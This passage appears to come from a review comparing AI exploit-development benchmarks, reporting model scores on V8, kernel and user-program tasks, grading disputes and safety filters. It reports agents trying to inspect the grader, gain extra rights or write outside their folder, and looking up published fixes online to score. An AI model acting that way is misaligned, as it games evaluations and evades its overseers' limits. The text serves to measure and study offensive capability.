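| GPT-5.4 | 38 (7.3%) | 15 (8.1%) | 1 (0.5%) | 54 (6.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 (2.3%) | 2 (1.1%) | 1 (0.5%) | 15 (1.7%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 (1.9%) | 2 (1.1%) | 0 | 12 (1.3%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 (0.8%) | 3 (1.6%) | 0 | 7 (0.8%) |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 (0.8%) | 0 | 0 | 4 (0.4%) |

Each of the three best models solved about the same share of V8 tasks as of user-program tasks, although Wang and colleagues describe V8 as "substantially harder". The raw counts make V8 look harder because there are almost three times as many user-program tasks. The similar shares don't mean that V8 is as easy to exploit, because its heap sandbox was off and more of the user-program tasks may be impossible, since many of their bugs can only leak data. Within V8, agents did better on bugs reported by people than on those found by ClusterFuzz, a fuzzer.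 This makes sense because people tend to report bugs that could clearly do harm, while a fuzzer reports any crash.

The models' scores differed much more on the kernel tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 8% of the V8 tasks but one of the 193 kernel tasks. GPT-5.5, in a version dated seven weeks later, solved 22 of the kernel tasks. Its V8 score was less than double GPT-5.4's, so a benchmark without kernel tasks would not have shown the biggest change. Wang and colleagues treat success on kernel tasks as an especially strong sign of advanced ability, and these results support that view.

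GPT-5.5 also beat Mythos Preview on the kernel, 22 to 12. If the two models were equally good, a gap of this size would appear about one time in ten, so their order is uncertain. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, an Anthropic post by Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), says that Mythos Preview "consistently outperforms all other evaluated models" on ExploitGym and two other benchmarks. The kernel result is a reason to doubt that claim, although Mythos Preview did lead on ExploitGym overall, on user programs and on V8.

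Among the models with a published cost, GPT-5.5 was the most expensive per attempt and the cheapest per success. Dividing the cost of all its attempts by its 120 successes gives about $260 per exploit, compared with about $420 for GPT-5.4 and about $1,300 for Opus 4.6. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, cost $6.39 per attempt but more than $1,400 per exploit, because it almost always failed. An attacker who could pick out the promising bugs beforehand would pay less per exploit.

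The two leading models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, often solved different tasks. Both solved 91, while only Mythos Preview solved another 56 and only GPT-5.5 solved another 26. The other five models added four tasks that neither leader had solved, for a total of 190. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models use different strategies, but luck can also produce this pattern. When Pu and colleagues ran one model twice on their kernel bugs, it reproduced 71% of the bugs both times, counting only those it reproduced at least once. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both solved 91 of the 186 tasks that at least one of them solved, or 49%. The benchmarks differ, but luck probably doesn't explain all of the difference between the two models.

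### Breaking in through a different bug

An agent that gets the flag through some other bug has broken in, but Wang and colleagues don't count it as a success.

| Model | Flags captured | Successes with the assigned bug | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 67% |
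| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 78% |

GPT-5.5 succeeded through a bug other than the assigned one 90 times, and Mythos Preview did so 69 times. Usually the agent noticed a more powerful flaw nearby while studying the assigned one. Less often, it decided the assigned bug was useless and looked for another by reading the source code or, in a few cases, running a fuzzer.

This ability is important because nobody had pointed the agents to these other bugs. The bugs weren't necessarily new discoveries, though, since the targets are old versions of public software, and Wang and colleagues note that agents may already have known about some of the flaws.

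Successes are the better measure for a maintainer who wants to know how dangerous a particular bug is. Flags are more useful to someone who runs outdated software and wants to know whether an AI could break into it, because an attacker doesn't care which bug works. The leading models also look closer together on flags, where Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by 8%, than on successes, where it led by 31%.

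### Can an AI judge tell which bug the agent used?

Wang and colleagues used an AI agent to judge whether each exploit depended on the bug described in the task. The agent read the record of the run, the exploit, the original PoC and the bug description. Most runs had two judges, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and people decided the cases where they disagreed.

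To test the judges, two of the researchers independently examined 59 runs that had captured a flag. They set aside one because neither could tell which bug the agent had used. Of the other 58, they found that 30 had used the assigned bug and 28 hadn't. The GPT-5.5 judge's verdicts matched theirs on all 58 runs, and the Claude judge's matched on 56. Both of the Claude judge's errors were accepting an exploit for an unrelated bug.

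These are good results, though a perfect score on 58 runs is compatible with an error rate of about 5%. The two judges disagreed on 19 of the 313 flags they both scored, or 6%, so it was worth using two and having people settle the disagreements.

The runs of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 didn't have this protection. Anthropic did them itself, and only Claude judged them. In the audit, Claude wrongly accepted two of the 28 exploits that used another bug, or 7%. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be wrong. The audit is small, so the true rate could be as high as 24%, which would make about 21 wrong. Mythos Preview would still have 136 successes to GPT-5.5's 120, so a lenient judge probably doesn't explain its lead.

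The judge is also supposed to reject an agent that merely reproduces a public exploit, but the audit did not test this. The researchers checked only whether each exploit reached and triggered the assigned bug, so an exploit that the model had memorized in training would pass. This matters most for the kernelCTF tasks, because their solutions are public.

### Results with the defences on

Wang and colleagues then switched on the standard defences and had each agent retry the tasks it had solved. For user programs, these defences were ASLR and stack canaries, which are secret values that a program checks for signs that an overflow has overwritten nearby memory. The V8 and kernel tasks used the switches described earlier.

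| Model | User programs | V8 | Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 (23%) | 38 → 17 (45%) | 12 → 3 (25%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 (14%) | 27 → 3 (11%) | 22 → 8 (36%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 (5%) | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 |
| The other four models | 30 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 1 → 0 |

With the defences on, the four weakest models solved nothing. Mythos Preview kept 45% of its V8 successes and GPT-5.5 only 11%, a difference too large to be chance. This was Mythos Preview's clearest advantage in ExploitGym, and a test without the heap sandbox would have missed most of it.

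Part of the advantage may come from knowing published heap sandbox escapes, which some agents used. Some of the V8 tasks also involve bugs in the heap sandbox itself, and the sandbox may have added little difficulty to those.

Wang and colleagues write that agents still succeeded on 37 user-program tasks, 20 V8 tasks and 12 kernel tasks. These totals add together each model's successes, so a bug that two models exploited counts twice. The 20 V8 successes, for example, are Mythos Preview's 17 and GPT-5.5's three. If GPT-5.5's three were among the same 17, the agents exploited only 17 different V8 bugs. For the kernel, the number of different bugs is between eight and 12.

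As a share of all the tasks, Mythos Preview's 17 V8 successes are 9% and GPT-5.5's eight kernel successes are 4%. Both are probably underestimates, because Wang and colleagues turned the defences on only for tasks that an agent had already solved without them. Agents would have failed most of the other tasks again, but an agent that solves a task half the time could easily fail the first attempt and succeed on the second, even against the defences. The rerun also makes the defences look somewhat too effective, as explained earlier.

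### More time, early stopping and refusals

Mythos Preview hit the two-hour limit on 24% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 on 36%. Wang and colleagues also tried a six-hour limit with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, but considered it too expensive for the other models. Opus 4.6 reached about 15 successes within the first half hour and gained almost none after that. Mythos Preview kept solving tasks well after two hours, with no clear sign of levelling off.

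The six-hour runs raised the number of tasks that at least one model had solved from 190 to 239. Mythos Preview must have solved almost all of the additional 49, though it would have solved some of them on a second attempt even without more time. These runs don't show how GPT-5.5, which had run out of time more often, would have done in six hours.

Other agents stopped long before the limit. Opus 4.7's attempts lasted 14 minutes on average, compared with 67 for its predecessor, Opus 4.6. It solved seven tasks, fewer than half as many as Opus 4.6. Wang and colleagues lowered Opus 4.7's reasoning setting by one step because it kept stopping early. Its score therefore depends a lot on how soon it stops, and an attacker could tell it to continue.

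Refusals had little effect on the results. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks for safety reasons and GLM-5.1 refused 23. If GPT-5.4 had attempted those 36 and succeeded at its usual rate, it would have solved about two more tasks.

These refusals came from the models' training. Under their programmes for approved security researchers, OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off the separate filters that normally screen requests. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's filters back on, GPT-5.5 solved no tasks. The filters stopped 88% of its attempts before it had used any tools, and the rest got no further than exploring the environment. That test used the ordinary prompt, so it is weak evidence of how well the filters would stop an attacker who disguises the request. ExploitGym's scores show what the models can do for approved researchers and for anyone who gets around the filters, but not for ordinary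 customers.

### How much the comparison can bear

Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google co-wrote ExploitGym, which tested models from all three companies. According to the paper, the academic authors designed the benchmark and experiments, while the companies commented on the design, gave access to their models and helped run some of the tests.

Some cooperation was unavoidable because Mythos Preview wasn't on general release and GPT-5.5's filters would have blocked the whole experiment. But relying on cooperation means that outsiders can't easily repeat the most important results.

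The two accounts of Anthropic's runs don't fully agree. Cheng and colleagues say all models had identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues say Mythos Preview had an additional file of instructions. Two Anthropic researchers, Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, co-authored both accounts.

Some of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 could come from better instructions in the file. If the file encouraged the model to keep going, for example, it could have helped a good deal, given how much early stopping hurt Opus 4.7. It may also have made no difference. Running both models with and without the file would settle this.

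Each model also had only one attempt per task, so a second run could easily change the order of the four weakest models. But the gap on kernel tasks between GPT-5.5's 22 successes and GPT-5.4's one is too large to plausibly be luck.

Several design choices probably lower the scores. Wang and colleagues gave the agents no tools designed for exploitation and used one general prompt for nearly all of them. They gave no credit for anything short of code execution, a choice that Lee and Brumley dispute. Any impossible tasks among the 898 also lower the scores.

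### Later scores from the laboratories

By July 2026, Anthropic had dropped CyberGym because its best models were scoring close to the maximum. The company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, added ExploitGym instead. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes a similar problem with the April comparison between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. Scores on many of the benchmarks were near the maximum, which hid the gap between the two models until ExploitGym and ExploitBench appeared.

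Anthropic and OpenAI now use a version of ExploitGym with 869 tasks: 502 on user programs, 181 on V8 and 186 on the kernel. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which announced a new model family in July, gives these scores.

| Model | Time limit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 hours | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 hours | 24.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 hours | 33.7% |

Of the smaller models in the family, Terra scored 23.2% and Luna 12.4%.

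GPT-5.6 Sol's six-hour score is equivalent to solving about 293 tasks, more than the 239 that all the models in the May paper solved between them. At least a third of the tasks are therefore solvable, and Mythos Preview's 157 successes in May were at most about 54% of the solvable tasks.

OpenAI writes that Sol "almost doubles" GPT-5.5's score under the two-hour limit, but the score rose from 15.1% to 24.9%, an increase of 65%. The announcement's full results table lists Sol's six-hour score beside GPT-5.5's two-hour score, so the score there appears to more than double.

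OpenAI also ran the test on an internal service that is faster than its public one. When it converted the times to the public speed, some runs exceeded the time limit. Lee and Brumley object to this weakness of time limits.

GPT-5.5 has received at least three scores. It solved 13.4% of the tasks in the May paper and 15.1% in OpenAI's July test. Between the two, OpenAI reported a score of 25.95% for GPT-5.5 and 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to The Executive Brief's *OpenAI upgrades GPT-5.5-Cyber, boosts exploit success, and launches Patch the Planet*.

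Removing 29 tasks can't explain even the smaller of these differences. If GPT-5.5 had failed all 29, its May score would rise only to 13.8%. The 25.95% score is closer to the 23.4% of tasks on which GPT-5.5 captured a flag by any route in May, so OpenAI may have counted flags that time, or allowed more than two hours. Either way, a gap of a few points between scores from different documents is weak evidence that one model is better. Ranking GPT-5.5-Cyber's 39.5% above Sol's 33.7% without knowing the settings would also be a mistake.

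Anthropic shows its scores as charts. Opus 5 did much better than Opus 4.8 and came close to Claude Mythos 5 under the two-hour limit. In a later system card, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 improved on Mythos 5.

In both cards, each model judged its own exploits. The May audit tested only GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 as judges, so it doesn't directly measure how accurately the newer models judge. Even if no model favours itself, some may be stricter than others, so part of the difference between two bars in the chart could come from the judges. Using the same judge for every model would easily remove this problem.

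Memorisation is also a bigger concern for newer models. Opus 5's training data runs to May 2026, the month ExploitGym came out, and developers had fixed every bug in the benchmark before Wang and colleagues included it. So none of the tasks is certain to be newer than Opus 5's training data, whereas GPT-5.4's V8 exploit involved a bug reported after that model's training cutoff.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists ExploitGym as informational and relies on other tests to decide whether a model has crossed one of the company's risk thresholds. In one of these, an internal test, the model looks for bugs in widely used, well-defended software such as browsers and tries to exploit them. GPT-5.6 Sol worked on this for days and sometimes gained a controlled exploit primitive, but never produced a complete working chain on its own. OpenAI attributes this to poor judgement about which leads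 to pursue and how to turn a crash into control. ExploitGym gives the agent a bug and a PoC, which removes much of the difficulty of choosing leads, so a model can solve a third of its tasks and still be unable to break into a current browser by itself.

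## May 2026: two benchmarks built on browser engines

In ExploitGym, an agent that manages to read V8's memory but never runs its own code gets no credit. A few days after ExploitGym came out, Lee and Brumley published ExploitBench, which covers 41 V8 bugs and gives credit for such partial progress. SEC-bench Pro, from the same month, covers many more bugs and adds Firefox's engine, SpiderMonkey, but agents only have to cause a crash.

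### Sixteen achievements in five tiers

The agent gets the patch but no PoC, and has 300 turns to get as far as it can against V8 with its normal defences on, including the heap sandbox. In the main results, a model gets credit for everything it achieved in any of its three attempts at a bug. Cheng and colleagues write that the bugs come from the V8 Exploit Tracker, so they are probably easier to exploit than the average fuzzer report.

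Tier 5 is the lowest of the five tiers.

| Tier | Achievements | How the grader checks them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Run the patched function; run the patched lines | A build of V8 that records which lines ran |
| 4 | Make the vulnerable build stop differently from the fixed one; cause a sanitizer report; crash only the vulnerable build | Runs on both builds |
| 3 | Find an object's address; pass off a chosen address as an object; read and write memory inside the heap sandbox | Random challenges |
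| 2 | Find where three parts of the process are in memory; read and write memory outside the heap sandbox | Random challenges |
| 1 | Redirect the program to a chosen address; run the agent's own code | A random target address; a proof of code execution |

From Tier 3 up, the agent has to demonstrate the ability it claims, for example by fetching a hidden random number. To test code execution, the grader issues a random name, and the exploit must use that name in a harmless action that JavaScript cannot request. After the three rounds of grading, the agent learns only which achievements it earned, not why it missed the others.

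Agents can reach the tiers out of order. In one run on CVE-2024-2887, a WebAssembly bug, Mythos Preview could read and write memory inside the heap sandbox before it caused its first crash.

### How far the models got

The table shows the number of bugs, out of 41, on which each model reached each tier in the main test. In that test, the models worked without coaching and without their makers' own tools.

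| Model | Tier 5: reached the code | Tier 4: triggered the bug | Tier 3: control inside the heap sandbox | Tier 2: got past the heap sandbox | Ran its own code | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $203.93 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $29.56 |
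| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 | $35.45 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $6.49 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5.41 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.77 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.81 |

The models perform about the same on Tier 5, because the patch shows them which lines to reach. The eight publicly available models differ much more on the next two tiers. Five of them gained some control inside the heap sandbox, but only GPT-5.5 got past it. On CVE-2024-2887, GPT-5.5 redirected the program to an address it chose, which is one achievement short of running its own code.

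A pass/fail test of code execution would have given all eight public models zero, but the ladder shows that Gemini 3.1 Pro had partial control on 16 bugs and Haiku 4.5 on none. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 bugs with the same defences and turn limit, so the other models' failures on those 18 weren't due to impossible tasks.

Mythos Preview's 123 runs cost about $25,000 in total, or roughly $1,400 for each bug it fully exploited. Costs varied a lot. On CVE-2024-2887, it succeeded in all three runs at a median cost of $43.

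Lee and Brumley doubt that more turns would have helped the public models much. One of their reasons is that each step up the ladder takes roughly ten times as many turns as the one before, but their own numbers don't fit this. On the bugs it exploited, Mythos Preview typically had its first primitives by turn 40, could read and write inside the heap sandbox by turn 60, and ran its own code between turns 110 and 200. Their other reason, that stalled runs didn't bunch up at the 300-turn limit, is better, but some of those runs may have ended because the model gave up, not because it was unable to continue.

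### WebAssembly bugs and JIT bugs

Public models did best on WebAssembly bugs in which the engine mistakes one type of object for another. Several turned such bugs into primitives inside the heap sandbox, but none did so with a bug in the JIT compiler.

Lee and Brumley attribute the difference to how much of the engine an agent has to understand. WebAssembly has a small set of types, the relevant code is mostly in one place, and the path from a bug to an exploit primitive is short and well documented. For a JIT bug, the agent has to follow JavaScript code through several rounds of optimization and get the timing of compilation right.

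JIT bugs also rarely cause a crash, because the wrong machine code may only return 7 instead of 8. The agent must then find a way to turn that wrong result into a crash, so Tier 4 understates what an agent knows about a JIT bug.

Lee and Brumley conclude that the type of bug largely stops mattering for a model as capable as Mythos Preview. The evidence for this is thin. They count six of the model's 18 successes as WebAssembly type bugs and three as JIT bugs, and identify the other nine only as older bugs. Of the three JIT bugs, only the one labeled maglev is named after a V8 compiler. The other two are labeled ignition, which is V8's interpreter, and explicit-resource-management, which is a JavaScript feature. Mythos Preview clearly isn't limited to WebAssembly, but nobody can tell from these counts whether JIT bugs are just as easy for it.

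### Coaching and OpenAI's own tool

In a second version of the test, the program that runs the agent sends it automatic messages. If the agent goes 50 turns without using the grader, it gets an instruction to submit what it has. When three-quarters of the turns are used up, it gets an instruction to consolidate its progress, and if it stops early, it gets a request to continue.

The messages seem to have helped GPT-5.5, which gained control inside the heap sandbox on 22 bugs, up from 13. Kimi K2.6 went from none to three. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to eight, but this is probably weak evidence of how it responds to coaching, because its connection errors roughly tripled and cut runs short, and the number of bugs on which it reached the faulty code fell from 40 to 29. Mythos Preview got past the heap sandbox on 27 bugs, up from 21, but ran its own code on 16 instead of 18, a difference small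 enough to be chance. Its cost per run rose to $298.59.

Lee and Brumley also ran GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's command-line tool, which has its own instructions and way of managing long sessions. The model gained control inside the heap sandbox on 20 bugs and ran its own code on one, CVE-2024-2887, for $17.80. An average run cost about $10, a fifth of the price in the main test. A real attacker would probably use a tool like Codex, so this result is the more realistic one for GPT-5.5.

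### Eighteen bugs or 21

Mythos Preview's score was higher in press reports than in the paper. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark* (2026) reports that it reached the top tier on 21 of the 41 bugs. Cheng and colleagues explain that this figure combines runs with and without coaching. Mythos Preview exploited 18 bugs without coaching and 16 with it, so it must have exploited 13 both ways, five only without coaching and three only with it.

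Both numbers are correct, but 18 comes from three attempts per bug and 21 from six. The right figure for comparing Mythos Preview with other models in the main test is 18, though 21 is better evidence of what it can do at all. Infosecurity Magazine and The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* both call the coaching "human hints", which makes the result sound less autonomous than it was. A program sent the messages, and they contained nothing about the bug.

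GPT-5.5's score differs too. In the paper, it achieved code execution on one bug, while the leaderboard that Cheng and colleagues describe a week later shows two. Bugcrowd, the security company where Brumley is chief AI and science officer, also reports two, but adds that GPT-5.5 bypassed the sandbox for about half the vulnerabilities. In the paper, GPT-5.5 got past the heap sandbox on one or two bugs in each version of the test. It gained control *inside* the heap sandbox on about half the bugs, 20 with Codex and 22 with coaching, so Bugcrowd has probably confused the two tiers.

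The sources also disagree about who ran the tests. Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic supplied credits for its models but had no part in the measurements. Cheng and colleagues, who include several Anthropic researchers, write that Anthropic ran all the Claude models and sent the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. Automatic grading leaves little room for biased verdicts, but it can't confirm that the runs took place under the stated conditions, and Lee and Brumley have published the transcripts only for the public models.

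### The 429 submissions with fixed addresses

After the runs, Lee and Brumley used a program to search for signs of cheating. In 615 runs, it found the 429 submissions with fixed addresses mentioned earlier, none of which earned credit. Many were probably not attempts to cheat, since the standard example of such an address is an obvious placeholder number that an agent might leave in unfinished code.

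The search also found 19 cases of agents trying to inspect the grader or gain extra rights, and two cases of agents trying to write outside their own folder. The container blocked them.

This audit covered only 615 of the main test's 1,107 runs, or 56%. Five models with three attempts at each of 41 bugs would produce exactly that number. The audit may therefore have left out four models entirely, and Mythos Preview could be one of them.

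### The dispute with ExploitGym

Lee and Brumley present the two benchmarks as complementary, but they object to several of ExploitGym's design choices. They built ExploitBench mainly to find where an agent stalls. Wang and colleagues built ExploitGym as a large and varied test of whether agents can turn a vulnerability into an attack, so they report the share of its 898 tasks that an agent solves. ExploitBench is better for understanding a failure, but it covers only one browser engine, so it can't reveal a jump in kernel skills like the one between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and its 41 bugs are a small sample.

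The second disagreement is over AI judges. Lee and Brumley prefer fixed checks because the same submission gets the same result every time. They consider this especially important if a developer uses the benchmark to train a model, since an inconsistent grader would reward the wrong behaviour at random. They say their checks are aligned with the intended bug "by design", so no judge is needed.

That claim seems too strong. ExploitGym also has a fixed check, the flag, and uses its judge to decide which bug the agent exploited. ExploitBench compares the vulnerable and fixed builds when it checks for a crash, but it checks for primitives and code execution on the vulnerable build. An agent that exploited a different bug in that build of V8 would apparently get full credit. Agents often succeeded by exploiting a different bug in ExploitGym. This may be rarer in ExploitBench because the agent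 has the patch, but Lee and Brumley don't report how often it happened.

ExploitBench's test of code execution is also narrower than ExploitGym's, which accepts any route by which the agent starts the helper program that reads the flag. Lee and Brumley worry that this could reward shortcuts that wouldn't work in a browser, so they require the agent's own code to act on the part of V8 that runs a page's JavaScript. They acknowledge that this rejects some real exploits, and that ExploitGym's method is better for counting the bugs that allow any kind of code execution.

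The third disagreement is about defences. Lee and Brumley consider ExploitGym's default test, with the heap sandbox off, roughly equivalent to their Tier 3, but the results look very different.

| Model | ExploitGym V8, defences off | ExploitBench Tier 3 | ExploitGym V8, defences on | ExploitBench code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 20.5% | 85% | 9% | 44% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.6% | 32% | 1.6% | 0% |

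ExploitBench supplies the patch, allows three attempts and probably has more exploitable bugs. All three differences would raise its scores, so 44% and 9% can both be fair scores for the same model against the same engine. Tier 3 also requires only control over some of V8's memory, while ExploitGym's default test requires code execution.

The headline that no public model ran its own code needs a caveat, because GPT-5.5 did so three times in ExploitGym with the defences on and once in ExploitBench when it had Codex. Public models in May 2026 could get through V8's defences, but not reliably.

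Brumley warned at a conference in June that the results might not carry over to other targets, such as web applications. However, his company, Bugcrowd, wrote that public models could probably already fully exploit less hardened software. ExploitGym's results give little support to the assumption that softer targets lead to higher scores, since GPT-5.5 solved about the same share of tasks on user programs as on V8.

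### SEC-bench Pro: finding the bug without the patch

The first version of SEC-bench Pro had 183 bugs in V8 and SpiderMonkey, and the best scores were 32.0% on V8 and 38.8% on SpiderMonkey. Hwiwon Lee and colleagues revised it in July, and it now has 344 bugs: 103 in V8, 104 in SpiderMonkey and 137 in the Linux kernel. Google had paid more than $1.5 million in rewards for the V8 bugs alone.

The agent gets neither a PoC nor a patch. The prompt lists the source files to examine, the type of vulnerability and the error it should cause. The agent has 90 minutes to write an input that triggers the bug and isn't allowed to use a fuzzer. This is closer to bug hunting than the tasks in ExploitBench or ExploitGym are, although a real bug hunter doesn't know in advance which files contain a flaw.

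| Model | V8 (103) | SpiderMonkey (104) | Linux kernel (137) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49 (47.6%) | 46 (44.2%) | 106 (77.4%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 (35.0%) | 26 (25.0%) | 72 (52.6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23 (22.3%) | 29 (27.9%) | 54 (39.4%) |
| GLM-5 | 2 (1.9%) | 6 (5.8%) | 5 (3.6%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 (1.9%) | 3 (2.9%) | 3 (2.2%) |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 (1.5%) |

The three best models all did better on the kernel than on either browser engine. Lee and colleagues attribute this to how an agent reaches the bug. System calls are an explicit list of operations, so the agent searches for the right ones in the right order. In a browser engine, it has to write JavaScript that indirectly pushes the compiler or the memory manager into a particular state.

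ExploitGym found the kernel harder than V8, the reverse of the order in SEC-bench Pro. GPT-5.4 exploited 8% of ExploitGym's V8 bugs but only one of its 193 kernel bugs, whereas it triggered more than half of the kernel bugs in SEC-bench Pro. The two benchmarks use different bugs, but a gap this large suggests that kernel bugs are relatively easy to trigger and hard to exploit. If so, a benchmark that only tests for crashes would wrongly rank the kernel as easier to attack than V8.

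Opus 4.6 ran out of time on 208 of the 344 bugs. Among the bugs it finished, it succeeded on 61% for V8, 58% for SpiderMonkey and 91% for Linux, ahead of GPT-5.5 on all three. The bugs it finished were probably easier, so these rates don't show that it is the better model. Lee and colleagues used Opus 4.6 because safeguards blocked newer Claude models in their set-up, so the table also doesn't show how well Anthropic's best model would do.

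### Three ways to grade the same crashes

Lee and colleagues run every candidate PoC on the vulnerable, fixed, and latest versions of the software. An AI judge reads the output and decides whether the crash matches the intended bug. They compared this method with two simpler rules. One accepts any crash of the vulnerable version, and the other also requires the fixed version to finish cleanly. These are the results for V8.

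| Model | Any crash | Crash, and the fixed version finishes cleanly | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58 | 18 | 49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42 | 16 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42 | 17 | 23 |

GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 tie under the first rule because many of Opus's crashes came from something other than the target bug. All three models look nearly the same under the second rule, which rejects valid PoCs when the fixed version ends with a harmless error or still crashes because of a related bug. It rejected 204 of the 464 valid successes across all models and targets.

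The AI judge credited 455 successes, four of them wrongly, and missed 13 real ones. All the errors were on Linux. People determined the correct answers by reviewing the judge's verdicts, including those on every rejected PoC that had crashed the vulnerable version, so the comparison wasn't blind. It is still good evidence that the judge is much more accurate than either rule.

These results are relevant to the dispute between ExploitBench and ExploitGym. A fixed check works well when the agent can directly demonstrate an ability it has gained, such as reading a random number from memory, but less well for deciding which bug caused a crash. ExploitBench's strictest test in Tier 4 also requires a clean exit from the patched build, so it may miss some valid crashes. The best design would probably use random challenges to test abilities and a judge to decide what caused a crash.

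### Answers from the internet and unneeded root access

In earlier Linux runs, Codex agents had administrator (root) rights and internet access, and they used the internet to find answers. One opened the exact fix for its bug, and another downloaded syzbot's original reproducer. Under these conditions, GPT-5.5 solved 122 of the 137 kernel bugs and GPT-5.4 solved 105. In new runs without internet access and with stricter rules about privileges, they solved 106 and 72. Lee and colleagues changed several things at once, so we don't know how much of the drop came from losing internet access. They describe offline reruns only for Linux, so some of Codex's browser scores could include answers it looked up.

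The privilege rule matters because an ordinary user can reach 98 of the 137 kernel bugs. When Lee and colleagues replayed GPT-5.5's 73 earlier successes on these bugs from an ordinary account, 49 no longer worked. When the model had to work from an ordinary account from the start, it solved 78 of the 98, so it had apparently relied on root earlier because root was available. In 68 of those 78 cases, its program created a user namespace, so disabling that feature would have blocked most of the programs as written.

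The project also found three bugs that weren't in the dataset. One allowed an escape from the V8 heap sandbox, and Google paid $20,000 for it. Another was in V8 and received no payment. Somebody had already reported the third, which was in SpiderMonkey.

### Newer scores

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, gives these results.

| Model | ExploitBench | OpenAI's newer V8 set | SEC-bench Pro |
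|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | Not given | Not given |

Anthropic uses ExploitBench too, and its September system card reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Opus 5.

OpenAI doesn't explain what its ExploitBench percentages measure. They may be the average share of the 16 achievements, the measure Epoch AI takes from the public leaderboard. GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51 of 16 there, which matches the 34% that Anthropic gave it in June, as quoted by the security company FireCompass. By the same measure, Mythos Preview's average of 9.90 would be 62%. Sol's 78.5% probably isn't comparable with Mythos Preview's 18 of 41 bugs (44%), which is a different measure.

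A perfect score is easier to interpret, because on any likely measure it requires code execution on all 41 bugs. If so, all of ExploitBench's tasks can be solved, and Mythos Preview's 18 was well short of the maximum. A perfect score also means that four months after its release, ExploitBench could no longer distinguish better models from Astra.

SEC-bench Pro has not reached that point. Its scores are hard to compare across sources. Lee and colleagues measured GPT-5.5 at 58.4%, while OpenAI reported 63.1% in June, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. Astra's six-point lead over Sol is more trustworthy because OpenAI reported both scores together.

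OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen ExploitBench's bugs in training, so it built a new set of 20 serious V8 bugs that became public between June and August 2026 (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The agent has to run its own code in V8 and in official Chrome releases for Linux, and partial progress doesn't count. Astra succeeded 39.0% of the time.

Memorisation could explain part of Astra's fall from 100% to 39%, but the fall doesn't mean that Astra had memorised most of the old answers. The newer versions of Chrome may have stronger defences, and OpenAI notes that some of the 20 bugs may not allow code execution at all. Sol's fall from 78.5% to 5.5% is even harder to interpret because the first figure probably includes partial credit.

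OpenAI also calls Sol's 5.5% score an artefact of the 300-turn limit. Sol scored 11.5% with fewer such restrictions. Turn limits can therefore distort scores, as can the time and spending limits that Lee and Brumley reject. Astra's score is still more than three times as high, so the limit doesn't account for most of its lead.

During the test, Astra found two previously unknown vulnerabilities and used them in an exploit chain, so some of its 39% score may also have depended on bugs OpenAI had not assigned.

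## September 2026: KEX-bench tests control over Linux and Windows kernels

Until September 2026, tests of AI agents on kernel bugs required either a crash or a complete exploit. Jang and colleagues built KEX-bench to test the steps in between. An agent gets a known kernel bug and has to turn it into a specific exploit primitive, such as the ability to overwrite a chosen piece of kernel memory. The agent doesn't have to gain administrator rights.

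The 45 tasks come from 20 Linux bugs and 20 Windows bugs. A few of the Linux bugs supply more than one task.

| Primitive | What the agent must do | How the grader checks it | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address leak | Find out where the kernel is in memory, despite KASLR | Compares the agent's answer with the real address | 9, Linux |
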